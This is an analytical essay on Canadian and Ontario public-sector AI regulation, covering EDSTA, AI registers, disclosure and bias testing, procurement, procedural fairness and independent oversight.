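Christopher Parsons, director of research and technology at the office of Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell" in April 2026. According to Urosevic (2026), in *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*, he also praised the Act as timely and "highly laudable", but complained that the key protections had to come from regulations that did not exist. The text of the Act supports his complaint where AI is concerned.

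### The government's reasons

The Government of Ontario's *Strengthening cyber security and building trust in the public sector* explains that the government wanted a common definition of AI across the public sector and promised to develop the regulations later with ministries, public bodies, experts and the public. Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible, said in a release on Ernie Hardeman MPP's page *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online* that the bill would provide "a strong framework for artificial intelligence governance". The government presented the whole Act as a response to rapidly changing technology.

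These are reasonable arguments, and the Commission's own model relies on similar ones. A hospital and a small town do not need identical rules, and cabinet can amend a regulation faster than the legislature can amend a statute. But the Commission wanted the main duties in the statute so that legislators would have to debate any change to them. Under EDSTA, cabinet can decide which bodies have duties, what those duties are and when they start, and it can choose not to impose any.

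The rest of the legislation makes this choice harder to justify. The cyber security regulation followed less than 14 months after the Act came into force. It requires hospitals, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to report critical incidents within 72 hours of confirming them. EDSTA was one half of a larger bill, the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024). The other half added duties directly to the privacy statute for provincial institutions. Since July 2025 these institutions have had to prepare a written privacy assessment before collecting personal information, unless a regulation exempts them, and the privacy commissioner can review their practices. The legislature was therefore willing to impose direct duties, with independent oversight, for privacy.

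### The rules that apply in the meantime

Ontario's Responsible Use of AI Directive sets requirements and principles for ministries and provincial agencies. The province invites other organizations to use the principles in their own policies but does not require it. The Directive is an advance on 2021, when Ontario had no equivalent of the federal Directive. It would still not help the claimant with the fraud score, because her municipality is neither a ministry nor a provincial agency.

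The province's privacy and human rights commissions have tried to fill the gap with guidance, jointly publishing principles in January 2026 that cover an AI system from design to retirement. Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) describes them as setting clear expectations for public institutions. The principles are not legally binding, but older statutes can give some of the same ideas legal force. Urosevic reports that the privacy commissioner's office expects privacy and algorithmic impact assessments before a system goes into use, and that it had already enforced its positions in a decision about biometric exam monitoring at McMaster University. This kind of enforcement depends on a system's use of personal information, so it may not help someone whose complaint is that a score was wrong or unfair.

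### Ottawa's strategy

The Commission followed its 2021 paper with submissions to Ontario that year and in 2024, and in October 2025 it called for a federal statute on public-sector AI. Such a law could give people enforceable rights, which the Directive does not.

The federal government released its national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. The first of its six pillars is about protecting Canadians and democracy, and the strategy treats trust as the foundation for adopting AI (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, 2026). Around the same time, the government introduced a ban on social media for children under 16 and a long-awaited privacy bill (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would impose a duty to act responsibly on AI chatbot companies (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill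 a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026).

These measures show that Ottawa was prepared to legislate on AI, but it prioritized companies and children's online safety, and none of the measures is the statute the Commission wanted.

Canada's privacy regulators were also still asking for binding rules. On 29 October 2026, *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026) urged governments to require by law that anyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health care have an effective accountability framework.

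### Rules for criminal justice

The 2021 paper left criminal justice to later work, and the Law Commission of Ontario returned to it in *AI in Criminal Justice*, published in October 2026. By then police forces were adopting facial recognition, video analytics, AI-assisted reports and predictive policing, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The Commission's 29 recommendations belong to the cascading framework's second tier, which contains the rules for particular fields.

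The Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview* lists some of the specialized rules that the 2021 paper referred to. They include new rules for evidence that AI creates or enhances, which would need both federal and provincial action, and measures to give accused people and their lawyers meaningful access to justice. The access to justice measures build on the Commission's 2020 study, which argued that regulating the tools would not be enough unless defendants also had a practical way to challenge them.

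Other recommendations more closely resemble the missing first tier. The Commission wants a provincial statute to set baseline requirements for AI in criminal justice, along with a risk framework, a public registry, standard risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body. In 2021 it had expected general legislation to provide most of this for every field. Doing this for criminal justice alone makes sense while EDSTA has no AI regulations, and it would put the strongest rules where people can lose their liberty. But child welfare, social assistance and schools would each have to wait for their own statute or for cabinet to use its powers under EDSTA.

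The Commission expects the supervisory body to take time to set up. Until then, it would have existing institutions, including Ontario's Inspector General of Policing and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency, take on extra reporting and oversight work. The Commission's advisory committee included people from the police, the courts, legal aid, a civil liberties group and two provincial ministries. The Commission reports that participants in its consultations broadly agreed on the need for clear legal standards and meaningful oversight.

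## What should governments disclose and test, and who should check them?

A right to appeal an automated decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know software was involved. Thomas and colleagues therefore wanted governments to disclose their AI and automated decision-making systems, explain what data each one uses, test it for bias and let outsiders check the results. Ottawa and Ontario now publish lists of their systems, but neither list includes the results of bias tests or audits.

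### Public registers

By 2021 Amsterdam and Helsinki had jointly developed the best-known model for an AI register. Visitors to Helsinki's site could read a short overview of each system, open a more detailed account and send the city feedback.

Ontario's own catalogue listed eight tools in March 2021, including a COVID-19 self-assessment, several agricultural tools and a questionnaire that told visitors whether they should enter a courthouse. The questionnaire's entry explained its purpose and acknowledged that a result could affect someone's access to a courthouse. But the technical description covered only the software behind the web page, and not which answers would keep a person out.

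Thomas and colleagues called the catalogue a good start but wanted to make listing mandatory across the provincial government. Ontario already required every ministry to keep an up-to-date inventory of its datasets, so there was a precedent. They also suggested that governments might disclose less about lower-risk systems, because there may be little need to post information about systems that affect nobody's rights. That would keep a register readable, but a department could then leave a system out by rating it harmless, and nobody outside would know about the rating to dispute it. Giving every system a one-line entry would avoid this with little extra work.

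The federal government published its first register of AI uses on 28 November 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reported over 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early research to tools in full use. The register left out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. Officials compiled it from existing records, including impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The Government of Canada (2025) warned that some entries were therefore incomplete.

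Ontario's old catalogue is still online, but the Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page marks at least two of its eight entries as under review and closed to the public. The province's main list is now *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, which gives nine facts about each use. One entry describes an internal assistant, launched in May 2024, that drafts and summarizes text for public servants.

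| Information in each entry | Federal register | Ontario's list |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | Yes | Yes |
| Who developed it | Yes | No |
| Data used | Yes | Yes |
| Whether users are notified | Yes | No |
| Human role | No | Yes |
| Link to an impact assessment | No | No |
| Results of bias tests or audits | No | No |

Ontario may not have to publish its whole list of AI uses. The province says its Responsible Use of AI Directive requires publication. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, reads the directive as requiring ministries to report their uses internally, but to tell the public only when people interact directly with a system or when it is used to make a decision about them. If she is right, the government could stop publishing the other entries without breaking its own rules.

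Scassa suggests that Ottawa expand the register to include links to impact assessments, the stage at which a human is involved, and information on performance, complaints and audits. The government has promised some of this. Under its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the register is supposed to show how developers trained each model and what departments do about bias, quality and privacy. In June 2026, officials had a second version in draft, due by the end of the year.

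Ontario's list covers only the provincial public service, so it also omits many of the bodies that worried the Commission most, such as municipalities and children's aid societies. Scassa reports that the broader Dutch national register includes municipal systems and has 13 entries on policing, among them facial recognition and predictive policing. She accepts secrecy for national security and defence against cyberattacks, and more caution about some fraud detection. But the Dutch entries show that a government can disclose police systems in general terms.

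### Data disclosure and the gaming objection

A register entry tells people that a system exists. To judge whether the system is sound, they need to know more about its data and design. For systems with significant impacts, Thomas and colleagues asked governments to disclose:

1. The training data.
2. The policies and criteria for design and testing.
3. The factors the system uses and the weight of each.
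4. The thresholds and data behind labels such as "high risk".
5. The outcome data that developers used to validate the system.
6. What the system forecasts, and over what period.
7. The criteria for evaluating the system, and the results.

The choice of what to predict can matter as much as the mathematics. For instance, if a welfare department trains a "fraud" score on past overpayments, the score will also flag people who made honest mistakes on a form.

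Many officials object that disclosure invites gaming, where people change their behaviour or answers to get a better score. They are particularly wary of releasing source code. Thomas and colleagues mention this objection but do not answer it, and it has some merit. If claimants learned that a department checks every claim above $2,000, some would claim $1,990, so a fraud unit has a good reason to keep its exact thresholds and weights from the public.

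But most items on the list would not help anyone cheat. People cannot game a system by learning how often it is wrong, and a defendant cannot change his past convictions after learning how much they count. The list does not include source code. Where secrecy is justified, a department could still show the thresholds to an independent auditor or a court. Training data raise a different problem because they may contain thousands of people's benefit or police records. Where the federal Directive required publication, it let departments describe the training data instead of releasing them.

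### Trade secrets and procurement

In *State v. Loomis*, the company that owned COMPAS did not disclose how it calculated scores because the software was proprietary. Loomis could therefore challenge the judge's use of his score, but not the calculation. He could not check whether factors such as education and employment were standing in for race or gender, or whether anyone had properly validated the predictions.

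Thomas and colleagues argue that trade secrets should not shield a government's systems from scrutiny, and that a government keeps its legal duties when it buys software. They want procurement rules to establish both principles. They recommend drawing ideas from guidelines by the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence, which advise public bodies to assess their data before they start buying, use a team with varied expertise, avoid "black box" algorithms and dependence on one vendor, and plan for scrutiny throughout a system's life.

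A government has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, and that is when the federal Directive has departments secure the right to inspect and test proprietary software. Someone in Loomis's position would also need the contract to let the department share what it learned.

Rules of this kind can still fail if buyers give them little weight. The Auditor General of Ontario examined how Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, chose vendors of AI scribes, which turn conversations between patients and health professionals into medical notes. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, bias controls for 2%, and a presence in Ontario for 30%. None of these criteria had a minimum mark, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. In tests with simulated consultations, systems from 12 of the 20 approved vendors recorded a different drug from the one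 the doctor had prescribed. AI scribes do not decide anyone's legal rights, but a ministry could score bids for a benefits system in the same way.

### Discrimination and bias testing

A model trained on records of past discrimination can repeat it, as American risk assessments that used arrest data did. A model can also discriminate because it has too little data about a group. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2019 Ontario government discussion paper that warned of algorithms that fit the largest groups in the data and neglect a marginalized one. Suppose 95% of the people in a dataset belong to one group and 5% to another. A model that is always right about the first group and wrong about 40% of the second is still 98% accurate overall, so a developer who looks only at the overall figure will miss the problem.

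The Commission wanted mandatory audits for accuracy, effectiveness, efficiency and bias, along with standards for preventing discrimination in data. Ontario's Document Verification Service shows why a duty to test needs a standard that the tests must meet. The service uses facial recognition to confirm the identities of people registering for online government services, which may later include social assistance. Ontario's AI directive already requires representative test data. But the vendor's 2022 test covered only 214 people, a sample described as "too small" in the test report, and a 2023 test of the defences against impostors covered only people aged 18–30 and 51–70. The Auditor General found that the ministry had not challenged these reports and had no plan for more representative testing.

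In a sample of 214, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 11 members. Even if the system wrongly rejected 15% of people in that group, all 11 would pass about one time in six. A data standard could set a minimum number of people from each group. Such a standard would have required the ministry to reject the vendor's test. The ministry has since agreed to check that vendors' samples are large enough and represent Ontario's population.

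Bias testing also requires deciding what counts as fair. For example, an agency might use a score to flag fraud among 1,000 claimants in each of two neighbourhoods, with 100 fraudulent claims in the first and 50 in the second. The score flags 100 people in the first neighbourhood, 60 of them correctly, and 50 in the second, 30 of them correctly. In both neighbourhoods, 60% of the flags are correct and the score catches 60% of the fraud. But it wrongly flags 4.4% of honest claimants in the first neighbourhood and 2.1% in the second. A regulator could call the score fair or unfair, depending on which of these rates it compared.

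Thomas and colleagues mention "metrics of fairness" but leave the details to their 2020 study. They do describe an American bill that sets out what should happen after a test finds a disparity. An organization whose use of personal data put a protected group at a disadvantage would have to prove that it did not discriminate intentionally, that the use was strictly necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose, and that no reasonable alternative would discriminate less. The bill does not settle which measure of fairness is best.

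The Commission also wanted an explicit commitment that AI systems would comply with the Charter and human rights law. The 2021 Directive referred to administrative law and "applicable" laws, but did not expressly require such compliance. Thomas and colleagues argue that the commitment would improve legal certainty, accountability and public trust, though they concede that it might be "technically unnecessary", since the Charter binds the government whatever a directive says.

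Repeating an existing duty adds little certainty because it gives officials no guidance on what to do. The accountability argument is better, since the Commission also wanted departments to record their assessment of Charter compliance in the impact assessment, where others could question it. The Supreme Court of Canada's 2018 decision in *Ewert v. Canada* suggests that a specific duty can achieve more than a general right. Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged risk assessment tools that the federal prison service had not shown to be valid for Indigenous offenders. His Charter claims failed, but the court declared that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about offenders.

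### Procedural fairness and explanations

In 2008 the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that procedures from the last century could not manage automated decisions. She proposed "technological due process", whose main elements are transparency, accuracy, accountability, participation and fairness. A hearing can correct a mistake in one case, but if the mistake is in the code, the software will repeat it in every similar case until someone examines the program. Protection therefore has to begin when developers design the system. Scassa praised the federal Directive for attempting this and called the approach "procedural fairness by design".

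Scassa and Jennifer Raso, another law professor, nevertheless found that the Directive and Canadian administrative law left several questions open. One was whether the Directive's notices would satisfy the duty of fairness. A claimant who reads on a web page that software helps decide claims does not learn what evidence she needs to rebut. Another was what a hearing means when software has already evaluated some of the evidence, since an official who sees only a score may never consider the documents behind it.

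"Regulating AI" also asked what the Directive meant by a "meaningful explanation". An explanation such as "Your risk score was 82" gives a claimant nothing to dispute. If the department tells her that her reported income for March does not match her employer's records, she can correct any error. The 2023 amendments partly answered the question by specifying what an explanation must cover.

The last question was how closely courts should review a decision that software made or assisted. The Federal Court gave a partial answer in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), after an applicant for a work permit objected to immigration officials' use of a program called Chinook. The court found that an officer had made the decision, and it reviewed that decision for reasonableness, as it would have if no software had been involved. This approach lets judges apply familiar law, but a court that looks only at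 the officer's reasons may not discover that a program influenced which applications received closer scrutiny or made the same error in thousands of other files.

In June 2022, the Commission published *Accountable AI*, which takes up the legal questions that *Regulating AI* had postponed. The Commission says the paper covers benefits, child protection, immigration and regulatory compliance, and examines how human rights and administrative law need to adapt to government AI. It also deals with litigation over AI decisions, so it is more useful than *Regulating AI* to a lawyer representing a client.

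### Who checks the system, and who checks the government?

Thomas and colleagues separate the review of individual systems from oversight of a government's use of AI as a whole. For individual systems, they adopt standards written for criminal risk assessments by the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Researchers should be able to examine a tool's design and training data before and after launch, and an independent outside body should oversee regular audits. Governments should publish the results, with redactions to protect privacy.

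The federal Directive's peer review fell short of an independent audit in 2021 because the experts could be government specialists or vendors under contract. A department could therefore comply without a review by anyone independent of government and its money. Peer review also took place before launch, while an audit can find problems that appear only after months of use.

The Commission wanted independent review to be mandatory and to include data scientists, lawyers and members of the communities most affected. A benefits claimant who cannot assess a fraud model's code may still know that people in her position often have irregular incomes, which the model could wrongly flag as fraud. Cost is a more serious problem, because a small town could not easily assemble these reviewers for every tool it buys, and *Regulating AI* does not say who would pay.

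Someone must also review systems across departments, because a reviewer who sees one system at a time cannot tell whether several agencies are relying on the same faulty data. The Commission found many models for this work. Manitoba had an advisory body on emerging technologies. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, had proposed a federal Department of Digital Policy and a Chief Algorithmic Intelligence Auditor. New York City's mayor had created an officer position to coordinate good practice and support city agencies. That role is useful, but it does not provide independent oversight of the mayor's own administration.

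Thomas and colleagues support independent oversight in principle but do not settle who should provide it, partly because privacy and human rights commissions already do some of this work. Using these commissions would avoid creating a new institution, but their mandates cover only some of the possible problems. A new body could examine accuracy, fairness and cost together, though its work would overlap with that of the commissions.

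The Auditor General's 2026 report shows how much an existing watchdog can do. It uncovered the weak facial recognition tests and found that Ontario had not decided who should track AI projects after a steering committee of officials endorsed them, or how and when. But this was a single audit covering most of 2025, not continuous oversight, and it ended in recommendations.

### Guidance from Ontario's commissions

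In November 2024 the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission released an AI human rights impact assessment, the first based on Canadian human rights law. Public and private organizations can use this step-by-step guide to look for discrimination while designing a system. Unlike the federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment, it concentrates on human rights, and it is not binding. The two commissions are revising it after consultations and changes in the law.

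The Human Rights Commission and the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner followed with their joint principles in January 2026. According to Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence*, the two watchdogs meant them for private organizations as well as public ones. An AI system should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- protective of privacy
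- affirming of human rights
- transparent
- accountable

The details of the principles are close to what the Commission wanted in 2021. Lerners explains that they call for independent testing before a system goes into use and regular checks afterwards. Depending on the risk, people should be able to have an automated decision reviewed or opt out of automated decision-making. Institutions should keep records of training data and model logic, name someone with the power to shut a system down, and protect staff who report problems.

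These principles are not binding either, but they may carry more weight than an ordinary ethics code because the two regulators have said they will "ground our assessment of organizations' adoption of AI systems". A public body does not break the law just by ignoring them, and a complainant would still have to show a breach of privacy or human rights legislation. But the regulators would have told the body in advance what they expected.
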